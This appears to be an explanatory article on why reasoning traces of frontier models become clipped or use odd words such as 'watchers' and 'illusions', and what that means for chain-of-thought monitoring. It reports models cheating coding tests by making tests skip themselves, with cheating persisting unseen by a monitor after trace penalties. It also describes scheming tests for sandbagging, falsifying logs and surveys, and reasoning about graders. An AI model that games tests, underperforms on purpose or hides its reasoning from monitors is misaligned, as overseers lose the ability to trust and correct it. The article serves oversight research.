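# Terse and idiosyncratic wording in the reasoning traces of frontier AI models

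## How reasoning traces are produced, who can read them, and why their wording might change

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to tens of thousands of words, and most users never see it. Since 2024 OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and other developers have built such models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the text in the traces is ordinary prose, but between 2024 and 2026 people who read the raw traces also reported clipped grammar, private shorthand, stray foreign words, and terms such as "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" used where they made no obvious sense.

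The wording matters because developers read traces to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from several competing labs, calls this a rare opportunity for oversight and warns that more training of the same kind could make traces less like legible English. Researchers still disagree about what causes the odd wording and whether the published examples share a cause.

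### Writing a trace, one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

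A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to solving a hard maths problem on paper, where you write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

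*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a model whose format is public, to show that a reasoning trace is ordinary text between special marker tokens. The model has learned to put its working between these markers, and software uses them to separate the trace from the answer.

The reasons a trace holds information the model uses don't explain why that information should be in English. Korbak and colleagues concede that the tokens could in principle carry meanings nobody can decode. They attribute the use of English to a habit from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. William Merrill, a computer scientist who has studied the theory of these models, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything. Whether the habit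 lasts depends on later training.

### What the training rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full public account of how a reasoning model is trained. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate human-written examples, because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Training rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for putting the trace and the answer inside the right tags. Neither reward depended on how the trace was worded.

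For each question the model wrote 16 complete outputs, trace and answer together. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gave each output a single score, its advantage:

advantage = (this output's reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct outputs, from first token to last, and lowers the probability of the rest. If all 16 used the tags properly, the tag reward doesn't affect these scores, because subtracting the average removes any reward the outputs share. Every sentence in a successful trace gets the same score, whether it is clear or garbled.

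During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, although the training did not reward the word. Its traces also became hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), explains how this kind of training can reinforce accidental wording. If a model reasons well, repeats a word by mistake, and then gets the right answer, training makes both the good reasoning and the repetition slightly more likely. 1a3orn uses the term "spandrels" for wording that serves no purpose and persists because nothing in training removes it. A commenter on the post quotes Meta's paper on its coding model CWM, which reports that gibberish usually lowers reward and fades early in training,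 but can increase later once some gibberish attempts succeed and training reinforces them.

GRPO penalizes the model for straying too far from a reference copy, but this penalty was weak in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Because the reference copy changed about 25 times, the penalty could slow a change in language but would not reverse one.

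*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that prominent published training recipes still mainly reward outcomes. Training for released models is more complicated. For R1, the model it intended people to use, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of example traces in a conversational style, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. That reward made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters write both the trace and the answer, so training answers to please people can indirectly change the trace too. The wording of a released model's traces reflects all of these stages, and developers rarely publish the details.

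### Who reads the raw text

The developer can read the full traces. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using an older model, GPT-4o, to read a newer model's traces during training and flag attempts to cheat on coding tasks. When OpenAI penalised the newer model for traces that the monitor flagged, some cheating continued, and the monitor missed almost all of it. OpenAI therefore advised developers against putting strong pressure on the traces, and suggested that a separate model could summarise them for users. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described universal monitoring of the model's internal work, including its traces.

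A few outside evaluators can read the traces by agreement with the developer. In November 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (copies saved at different points in training). It found "non-standard language" in several, but called the sample too small for confident conclusions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. The same terms applied when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions in either case.

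Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR raw traces for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of them could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without outsiders knowing. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, has seen traces of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of training, according to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. Observing how a word's meaning changes during training requires this kind of access.

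DeepSeek and others publish the parameters of their open-weight models, so anyone with enough hardware can run one and read every token it generates. People without the hardware can pay a hosting company for access.

The public has limited access to the reasoning traces of closed models. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the "thinking" ChatGPT displays is a summary of the real trace. A summary is useless as evidence about wording because a second model may have chosen the words. Developers and evaluators publish samples of traces, and a few others have leaked, including one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ronacher explains that models keep scratch work out of the answer by learned convention, so it can leak when a prompt confuses the model about where it is writing.

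The evidence about closed models is therefore skewed. Evaluators' excerpts come disproportionately from tests of cheating and deception, because that is what they look for, and an editor picks the striking lines. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* guessed that the oddest published o3 excerpts might be one-in-a-thousand selections. The commenter withdrew the guess when others pointed to word counts showing that the strange terms were common, but still held, fairly, that the published examples were hand-picked. An excerpt can show that a wording occurs, but measuring how often it occurs requires a count over traces that nobody selected for strangeness. For closed models, only the developer or outsiders it invites can make that count.

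Researchers can make such counts with open-weight models, but these are different models, and sometimes they are run through a host whose copy may be faulty. Korbak and colleagues worry that if every trace were published, developers would feel pressure to train traces to look respectable, which would alter the traces people wanted to see.

### Three kinds of odd wording

Reports tend to call all unusual wording "compressed" or "alien" language. Those labels cover at least three different things, which cause readers different problems. The examples here are invented.

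One kind of terse wording drops function words, which are articles, forms of "be", pronouns and other small words that carry grammar more than content. "The train is late, so we should take the bus" becomes "Train late. Take bus." Any fluent reader can put the missing words back, and people write this way in shopping lists and lab notebooks.

Models sometimes invent abbreviations in their reasoning traces. A model planning a building job might write "Plm = plumber, Elc = electrician. Plm before Elc, Elc not Mon." The definitions are usually somewhere in the trace, so a patient reader can follow it, but someone who sees only a later excerpt may not understand the abbreviations.

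Some reasoning traces contain ordinary words used in unusual senses. In "Finish the report early, the orchard may look at it", for example, "orchard" has come to mean whoever grades the work. This kind of wording is the hardest to catch because the grammar is fine and every word is in the dictionary, so a reader can take the sentence at face value or dismiss it as nonsense. Readers can work out the meaning only by comparing many uses of the word. In a March 2026 OpenAI study of o3, terms for oversight such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" took extensive manual review to spot.

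A single trace can contain all three, along with foreign script or one word repeated a dozen times. Measuring one reveals little about the others. For example, counting missing articles won't detect an odd word like "orchard".

"Neuralese" properly means reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers and never becomes text. Fortune (2026) and Hashim discussed this prospect in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra reuses some of its layers to do more computation before each token. The press also uses the word for odd written text, which differs because people with access can still read the tokens and try to work out what they mean.

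### The explanations and what each predicts

The most popular explanation is pressure to save tokens. Long traces are expensive and slow to generate, and some developers apply a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens. If the odd wording is compression, it should express the same content in fewer tokens, not just fewer characters, since an abbreviation can break into more tokens than the word it replaces. A reward for correct answers doesn't create this pressure by itself, so anyone who explains a clipped trace this way should be able to identify where the pressure came from. R1-Zero had no length penalty, and its traces grew longer through training, with a further jump when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

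**Sampling and serving noise** would explain odd wording as the result of chance or a faulty deployment. Sampling picks an unlikely token and later text builds on the mistake, or a host runs a damaged copy of the model. Oddness should then vary with the host and the settings even when the model is the same, and answers should get worse where the text does. Temperature can have this effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 for the last stage of training because higher values produced incoherent text. Noise is a poor explanation for a single odd word that recurs in thousands of separate traces, since random errors should differ from one trace to the next.

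**Drift** is a gradual move away from ordinary usage that happens because nothing keeps the language fixed. Drift in a word's meaning is called semantic drift. If drift is the cause, an unusual usage should grow from one checkpoint to the next without making traces shorter. OpenAI found something close to this in o3. Over training, "watchers" and similar terms became more frequent and referred more often to an overseer outside the task. In one test, the share of traces that discussed such oversight rose while trace length stayed roughly flat.

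1a3orn proposes testing whether drifted wording helps the model reason by deleting the odd words and measuring the change in accuracy. A large drop suggests the model was using them, while little or no drop suggests they are a by-product. A commenter points out that deletion also leaves the model with text unlike anything it would have written, which could lower accuracy even if the words served no purpose.

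1a3orn also argues that if drift were a pure random walk, forcing a model back to ordinary language should not hurt its performance, yet DeepSeek's language reward lowered R1's performance slightly. But a reply under *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that the same small drop would appear if R1 had been copying human shorthand, since the reward would penalise that too. The DeepSeek result therefore does little to settle why the wording changed.

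**Imitation of human notes** is a separate explanation for terse wording. Pretraining data includes forum posts, worked solutions and hasty notes, and on this view a model working on a long problem slips into the style of a person doing the same. This predicts note-takers' habits even when they don't help the model, such as abbreviations that save no tokens, or typos made in a hurry, which token saving doesn't predict. Both explanations predict missing articles, so distinguishing them requires cases where the human habit differs from the spelling that uses fewer tokens.

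The last candidate explanation is **inheritance from earlier models**. Developers often train new models on old traces, either in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen example texts. The new model will probably pick up its predecessor's odd wording. If so, the same odd words should appear in related models, be present in the new model before its own reinforcement learning begins, and fade if the developer filters them out of the examples. Inheritance can explain why a later model uses a strange word, but not why the first model in the line started using it.

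## OpenAI's clipped English, from the o1 samples to the 2025 olympiad proofs

In the raw model writing that OpenAI has published, later samples leave out more function words than earlier ones. The earliest samples, from September 2024, are mostly complete sentences. By July 2025, an experimental model was writing mathematical proofs with lines like "So cannot." The samples come from different models doing different tasks, so they don't measure a trend.

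### The o1 samples of September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and included raw traces from an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI wrote that it could not train "user preferences" onto the trace, because it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts. That suggests nobody had polished the wording for readers. OpenAI did not say whether training penalised long traces.

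In one sample, the model has to break a cipher from a single worked example. It eventually finds that each pair of cipher letters averages out to one letter of the message. For example, o and y are the 15th and 25th letters of the alphabet, so they average to the 20th, T. Most of the trace OpenAI published is grammatical, if informal, as in "Let's test this theory." A few lines are clipped, such as "Try to find mapping from letters to letters", which lacks an article, and "Doesn't match", which lacks a subject. When a step works, the model often writes a word of encouragement, such as "Success!", "Perfect!" or "Good".

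The trace is repetitive. The model miscounts a 20-letter string as 22 letters and writes out nearly the same list of letter pairs seven times before it finds the mistake.

In July 2025, commenters in an online discussion of the olympiad proofs disagreed about whether the o1 samples already had the same style. One cited the o1 post as an early example. Another looked at a trace from the post and replied that its sentences were grammatically complete. GAIR-NLP's *What does O1's Thought Look Like?*, which counts words in all eight published samples, mostly supports the second commenter. In the sample about an English-language question, the most common words are "the", "that", "to" and "is", which a clipped style would tend to drop. The model also uses connectives often in the maths sample, writing "Therefore" 48 times, "But" 42 times and "So" 38 times. The cipher trace averages only 4.3 words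 a line, mostly because the model puts each letter's number and each sum on a separate line.

The first commenter also had a point, if "style" includes remarks the model addresses to itself. The cipher trace has self-congratulatory remarks after each step, and similar ones appear in the olympiad proofs.

### Two traces from March 2025

The next samples come from OpenAI's work on detecting cheating in coding tasks, which used a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI printed two raw traces. In one, the model uses nearly full English to plan a cheat that makes every test skip itself: "This should skip all tests." The other trace is much more clipped, with phrases such as "Nothing problematic here", "may suspect auto-increment" and "Double-check succession property is just a getter". At one point the model writes "Depurate differently" where a programmer would write "debug"; the Spanish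 for "debug" is "depurar".

The second, clipped trace may not be a link between o1's style and that of the olympiad proofs, although some readers did compare the proofs with examples from this research. The trace comes from the training run in which OpenAI also penalised the model for reasoning that its monitor flagged. Because that penalty acted directly on what the model wrote in its trace, it could have changed the style as well as the content. The trace with near-complete sentences comes from the run without the penalty. But the two traces also deal with different tasks, one a short plan and the other a long hunt for a bug, so this single pair can't show whether the penalty caused the difference in style.

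### The olympiad proofs of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI gave that year's problems to an experimental reasoning model, with no tools or internet access. The model solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists, not the IMO, graded the proofs. OpenAI hired three for each proof and required them to agree.

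Alexander Wei, who led the project, posted the proofs online and apologized for their "distinct style", which he attributed to the model being very experimental. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the apology and many of the reactions.

The public saw only the olympiad model's submitted proofs, not its reasoning traces. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) called the language of the proofs "oddly telegraphic" and closer to a raw chain of thought than to a finished answer, but judged the logic perfectly human-like. OpenAI's released models normally kept rough work out of their final answers, and one commenter who had often asked o3 for proofs said that o3 wrote them very differently from the olympiad model.

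In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus compared the proofs to an informal talk by a mathematician who has little practice at giving them and keeps muttering reassurances. They found the style strange because every earlier language model had written proofs in smooth textbook prose, even when the proofs were wrong. They did not think the model should lose points for it.

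Other readers were split. One who had followed Google's proof of the same problem called OpenAI's "impenetrable". In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, Alex Meiburg reported that some people admired the writing as efficient and unambiguous, while others would mark a student down for it. Meiburg preferred it to the usual fault in language models' proofs, where a phrase like "by a standard result" covers an invalid step.

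Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official IMO grading, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. A typical line from Google DeepMind's *IMO 2025 GDM Proofs* (2025) begins "We will show that the possible values for k are". The IMO's president said that graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. So a model can solve olympiad problems without writing clipped proofs. However, Google had given its model a curated collection of high-quality solutions, which may have taught it how a proof should look. The finished proofs also don't show whether Deep Think's reasoning traces were clipped.

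### Counting the missing words

The passage that Epoch AI reproduces comes from Problem 3, about functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility rule. The model is proving that no odd prime r can divide a value f(n). It supposes that one does, and the rule then forces r to divide rⁿ − 1. But r already divides rⁿ, so dividing rⁿ − 1 by r leaves a remainder of −1, and the supposition fails. The model finishes the step like this:

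"r^n divisible by r, difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot."

In full English that would be:

"r^n **is** divisible by r, **so the** difference **is** -1 mod r, **which is** impossible. So **this** cannot **happen**."

Counting each piece of algebra as one word, the original has 11 words and the rewrite has 19. Seven of the eight added words are function words ("is" three times, and "so", "the", "which" and "this" once each), and the eighth is the verb "happen". A hand count using the rules of OpenAI's published tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, gives about 17 tokens for the original and 25 for the rewrite. The totals depend slightly on how the algebra splits, but the difference stays at eight because each added word is a single token. The clipped version has 42% fewer words but only about 32% fewer tokens, because the punctuation and algebra are the same in both.

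The fragments below show what is missing at each stage.

| Text | As written | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| o1 trace, September 2024 | "Try to find mapping from letters to letters" | article ("a") |
| o1 trace, September 2024 | "Doesn't match" | subject ("it") |
| Penalised run, March 2025 | "Nothing problematic here" | "there is" |
| Penalised run, March 2025 | "may suspect auto-increment" | subject ("we"), article ("an") |
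| Olympiad proof, July 2025 | "Need show also all terms multiple of 3" | subject ("we"), "to", "that", "are", plural ending |
| Olympiad proof, July 2025 | "difference -1 mod r, impossible" | connective ("so"), article ("the"), "is" twice, "which" |

Each o1 fragment lacks one word, of a kind people often drop in speech. The olympiad fragments lack several at once, including the "to" in "need to show", which English speakers rarely leave out even in notes. The model omits connectives less often than other words. It drops them inside sentences but begins many sentences with "So", which keeps the order of the argument clear. The vocabulary is ordinary, unlike the "overshadow" and "watchers" of o3's traces. A reader who knows the mathematics can put the missing words back without guessing.

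### Did the model write this way to save tokens?

Several readers thought so. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) shares a post by a user called dmvaldman, who argued that the olympiad model breaks the rules of grammar and spelling to save single tokens and gave three examples of odd spelling.

Omitting the space in "Not divisible by3" saves a token, because OpenAI's published tokenizers give a space before a digit its own token, while they usually attach a space before a word to that word. The o1 cipher trace also omits this space, but not consistently. The model writes "Sum: 6+10=16" with a space and then "Average:16/2=8" without one.

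"Let w= circumcircle" is weaker evidence, because its odd spacing saves no tokens over ordinary typing. According to the post, "w= circumcircle" takes four tokens and "w=circumcircle" takes five. The normal spelling, "w = circumcircle", should also take four, because the tokenizer joins the first space to the equals sign.

The third example is the singular "multiple" in "all terms multiple of 3". Dropping the "s" saves a token only if the tokenizer splits "multiples" in two, which is doubtful for such a common word. Omitting whole words from the same sentence saves more.

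The model's tokenizer is not public, so these checks hold only if it resembles the published ones. If it does, dropping function words reliably saves tokens, and odd spellings sometimes do. Some of the oddities look more like hasty typing than a way to save tokens.

The proofs are long despite their clipped sentences, which also counts against a strong pressure to be brief. Wei told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), that some ran five to ten pages. Marcus and Davis counted more than 300 lines of algebra in the answer to Problem 2 and found the answers to Problems 1 and 4 considerably longer than Google's. The model also writes "perfect" and "good", which add nothing to a proof.

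### Other explanations given at the time

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and explained that the small team had not worked as hard on readability, though OpenAI knew how to. Noam Brown, another member of the team, said they had found that ChatGPT could rewrite the proofs more readably and keep them correct. They posted the originals for transparency. This account explains why nobody removed the style, but not how the model acquired it. It does make it unlikely that too much training on human preferences produced the odd language, a guess recorded in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*.

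If OpenAI did not polish the proofs, the simplest explanation for their style is that the model learned to write this way in its reasoning traces and continued to do so in its answers. Online discussion settled on roughly this explanation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a partly similar case, in which a much smaller open-weight model solved the same five problems by repeatedly drafting, checking and revising its proofs. An expert review found that some of the final proofs "occasionally expose traces of intermediate reasoning". Working text can therefore end up in a finished proof, although the review did not report that this text was clipped.

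The leak explanation does not account for why the traces would be clipped. One possibility is a penalty on length, which could have applied to drafts even if nobody cared how long the final proof was. Brown said that the model thought for hours and was more efficient with its thinking, and that the system used several agents in parallel, but he did not say that "efficient" meant shorter wording. One commenter suggested that short drafts would help a system that keeps rereading and revising them, and that OpenAI may not have added a clean-up step at the end. That would fit a long proof written in clipped sentences.

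The style may instead come from the grading. Proofs have no single number for a program to check, so OpenAI needed another way to score them in training. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, told Scientific American that the project involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". If an automated grader scored whole proofs, the model would have learned to write in whatever form that grader rewarded. Meiburg, in Asher's thread, thought that proofs might have to be terse and explicit to make checking easier. If so, the model learned the style for the proofs themselves rather than carrying it over from elsewhere.

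These explanations can all be partly true, and the proofs alone aren't enough to distinguish between them. The proofs do show that a model can drop much of its grammar and still produce long arguments that experts check line by line and accept. Why it dropped the grammar depends on its training, which the team described only in outline. When asked about the training, Wei gave Scientific American only a general definition of reinforcement learning, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that they probably couldn't say much about the exact techniques. Seeing the model's drafts, or what its grader rewarded, would make it much easier to judge the explanations.

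## o3's recurring words: "overshadow", "illusions", "watchers"

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, repeatedly use English words such as "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "watchers", often where a reader can't tell what they mean. The olympiad proofs, by contrast, leave words out but use the remaining ones with their usual meanings.

Outsiders learned about this vocabulary from a study of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* announced the results in September 2025. The researchers needed to read the models' reasoning to judge whether the models deceived on purpose, so OpenAI gave Apollo Research rate-limited access to the raw traces of o3 and the smaller o4-mini during the project. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin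 that the odd wording was a side finding, which Apollo could document because it had access to the hidden traces for the first time.

Hobbhahn read out a sample in which the model is about to email someone a summary of results. It starts in plain English, with a figure for an improvement, and then becomes "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Later, "overshadow" appears three times in a row, followed soon after by a fairly normal sentence about providing an accurate and complete summary. Hobbhahn asked whether the model had schemed, and admitted not knowing what the text meant. The normal sentence suggests an honest summary, but the words before it might describe hiding something or might mean nothing.

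### How common the words are

OpenAI and Apollo found the most conspicuous words by counting. They compared how often each word appeared in the traces with how often it appeared in general web text, using word counts from 2017, before chatbots wrote any of the web. The comparison comes down to a ratio:

overuse = (uses per million words of traces) ÷ (uses per million words of web text)

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, a news report on the research, lists "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" among the overused words. One reader, citing the paper in an online discussion, said "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. If a word occurred once in every ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate would be six times in every thousand words, or two or three times a page.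 Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a word that recurs this often.

The ratio for "overshadow" is a maximum, though, and ratios come out large when a word is rare. The ratio also counts uses, not traces, so a few traces that repeat "overshadow" hundreds of times could raise it a lot. Web text isn't an ideal baseline either, because any model working through problems will use some words, probably including "therefore", much more often than web text does.

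An earlier copy of the same model makes a better baseline. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen said that the odd words were at first about as rare as they are on the web, then became far more common during capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems. So the high ratios reflect that training, not just the style of written reasoning.

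The subject of Apollo's tests doesn't explain the words either. The tests tempt a model to deceive, which might have prompted words like "illusions" and "watchers". But Schoen found that the odd words were even more frequent, per token of reasoning, when the model answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that give it no reason to hide anything. The mix of words also varied between tests, with "illusions" appearing constantly in some and "marinade" much more often in others.

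These counts are the main reply to the complaint that the published excerpts are cherry-picked. The commenter who withdrew the one-in-a-thousand guess still objected that a few uses of "overshadow" in a routine maths problem might look like dull filler, while the same word in a test of deception looks sinister. Schoen answered that the paper had nearly always printed randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones, and that the science questions were the kind of routine problem the commenter had in mind. The counts show that the words aren't rare, but not whether they meant anything in the science answers.

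### Words for whoever checks the work

Some of the words have a fairly steady meaning. The Decoder reports that "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" tended to accompany rule-breaking. Six months later, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, added "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which o3 increasingly used for whatever collects and scores its answers. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario in front of it.

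A frequency count picks out extreme outliers like "overshadow" but tends to miss words that look natural in context, such as "scoreboard" in a trace about a game or "aggregator" in one about data.

"Redwood" is another recurring word. METR noted in its evaluation of GPT-5 that the model sometimes recognised a test but credited it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not be mistaken about who wrote the test, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they studied most closely, the name came up more often than "OpenAI". The highest rate was 0.35 uses per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, according to a reader of the study.

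The model uses the label loosely. It sometimes appears in passages describing "similar tasks" that the model may have made up. Schoen recalled traces in which the model confidently matched the current test to a Redwood paper that contained no such test. An auditor who took the name literally would therefore wrongly conclude that the model knew who had written the test. The word reliably shows only that the model has connected the task with testing, deception or alignment.

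The capitalised "Myself" is harder to interpret. OpenAI's models write their trace in a channel labelled "analysis" and their answer in one labelled "final". A trace from late in o3's capabilities training contains the phrase "Myself (analysis channel) is internal". Schoen's best guess is that "Myself" means the particular running copy doing the reasoning, whereas "ChatGPT" is a name that many models have shared. Schoen saw traces from a game against another player in which the model supposed that its opponent was ChatGPT, which would cooperate because of its training, and that "Myself" could therefore betray it. But the trace quoted above also contains "Myself as ChatGPT", so the two names don't always refer to different things.

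"Craft" is the easiest of these words to interpret. Hobbhahn pointed out that a suspicious reader could take "let's craft" to mean something like "let's fudge the numbers", but thought that o3 used it neutrally. Schoen's account is consistent with this. The phrase tends to come when the model has finished exploring and is about to compose its answer, so its position in the trace is a good clue to its meaning, unlike that of "disclaim" or "illusions".

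### Words with no fixed meaning

Apollo first planned to compile a dictionary for "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", but Schoen said this failed because the meaning depended so heavily on context. When "illusions" makes sense, its meaning is close to ordinary English. In a phrase about having illusions of passing a test, for example, it means a false appearance. Schoen never saw it stand for something unrelated, such as a truck. But it doesn't consistently mean that the model is hiding something, and "disclaim illusions" sometimes appears without any context that explains it. Schoen also warned of a streetlight effect, in which readers understand the uses closest to English because those are the only ones they can recognise.

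Schoen and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, went through a trace from a test in which the model fills in a survey about what powers it would like in future. Near the end, the model writes, "For training to catch illusions, they want vantage of failing illusions." Schoen tentatively took this to mean that the developers need examples of deception to train a detector, and that the model is supposed to supply one. On that reading, "illusions" means deception and "vantage" means something like a view or a sample.

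Earlier in the same trace, the model lists upgrades it might receive, with the words "makes illusions" between internet access and a Python environment. The list makes sense without those words. A reader can't tell from the word "illusions" alone which of the two cases applies, so each use has to be judged separately.

The worst passages repeat the words in long strings. Schoen described traces in which the model seems to be trying to break out of such a loop, with remarks about going insane or needing to get "marinade" out of its brain. Whether or not the model felt anything, these remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that each "marinade" was a deliberate piece of code, because they describe the repetition as a fault.

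### How the words changed during training

If training changed what "watchers" meant, the change should show up in copies of the model from different stages. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took checkpoints from a stretch of o3's capabilities training, before OpenAI had given the model any safety training. They ran them on five of Apollo's tests:

| Test | What the model faces | What the test looks for |
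|---|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | A private survey affects its future powers. A review board then asks for a copy, and will refuse upgrades if the answers seek too much power | Changing the answers for the board |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | A quiz on which a high score will have a bad consequence, such as losing abilities | Getting questions wrong on purpose |
| Impossible Coding Task | A software problem with no solution | Claiming to have solved it |
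| Log Falsification | A measurement over the required limit, and a strong push to pursue a goal | Writing down a false value |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, with a similar push | Deceiving to raise its score |

For each checkpoint, the researchers counted uses of four words: "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". They then sorted the uses (with a language model, as Schoen remembered it) by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, "scoreboard" could refer to the tally of points in the game, which is inside the scenario, or to whatever grades the model's play, which is outside it. They then pooled the five tests and compared the checkpoints.

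Early in this training, o3 rarely used any of the four words. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In Schoen's rough description, a "watcher" might at first be a component that checks the answer to the problem at hand, while later traces include concerns that "watchers" may judge how the model answers.

More frequent use of "scoreboard" would not by itself change the mix of meanings o3 gives the word. In an invented example, an early checkpoint uses it 10 times, 3 of them for an outside grader, and a later one uses it 100 times. If the mix stayed the same, about 30 of the later uses would refer to an outside grader. If 80 did, the mix would have shifted too, which is the kind of change the study reports.

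However, the share of outside references can also grow because the model is writing about different subjects. Over the same training, and across a wider set of alignment tests, the share of traces in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes more about its graders will use any word for them more often in that sense. This probably explains much of the result for "reward", which is already the normal term for what a model receives in training. The explanation is less convincing for "aggregator", because few English speakers would call a grader that. A stricter test would look only at passages about graders and check whether "watchers" and "aggregator" had replaced plainer terms. Without such a test, the evidence for a change of meaning is good for some of the words and weak for others.

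In Log Falsification, trace length stayed roughly flat, so the growing talk of oversight did not come from longer traces. In the sandbagging test, the researchers also ran a version in which a low score, instead of a high one, would stop the model's deployment. Mentions of being evaluated increased over training only in the original version, where the model had a reason to do badly. A verbal habit unrelated to the situation would have increased in both versions.

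Schoen and Nitishinskaya picked these five tests because they were technically convenient to run, and say there is no principled reason to pool them. The rates of other odd words differ a good deal between tests, so the pooled result may not describe any one of the five very well.

### What safety training added

After capabilities training, OpenAI gave o3 safety training by a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The method includes supervised fine-tuning on example traces, so it directly shapes the wording of the reasoning. Schoen had assumed that o3's long repeated strings came from capabilities training, but changed this view in an online discussion after getting access to checkpoints from before safety training and finding that they lacked extreme repetition such as "disclaim disclaim illusions".

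The checkpoints suggest that the oddness developed in two stages. The survey trace comes from capabilities training and already contains many uses of "illusions", so the rare words and their shifting meanings predate safety training. The long loops appeared later, and Schoen now attributes them largely to the supervised fine-tuning.

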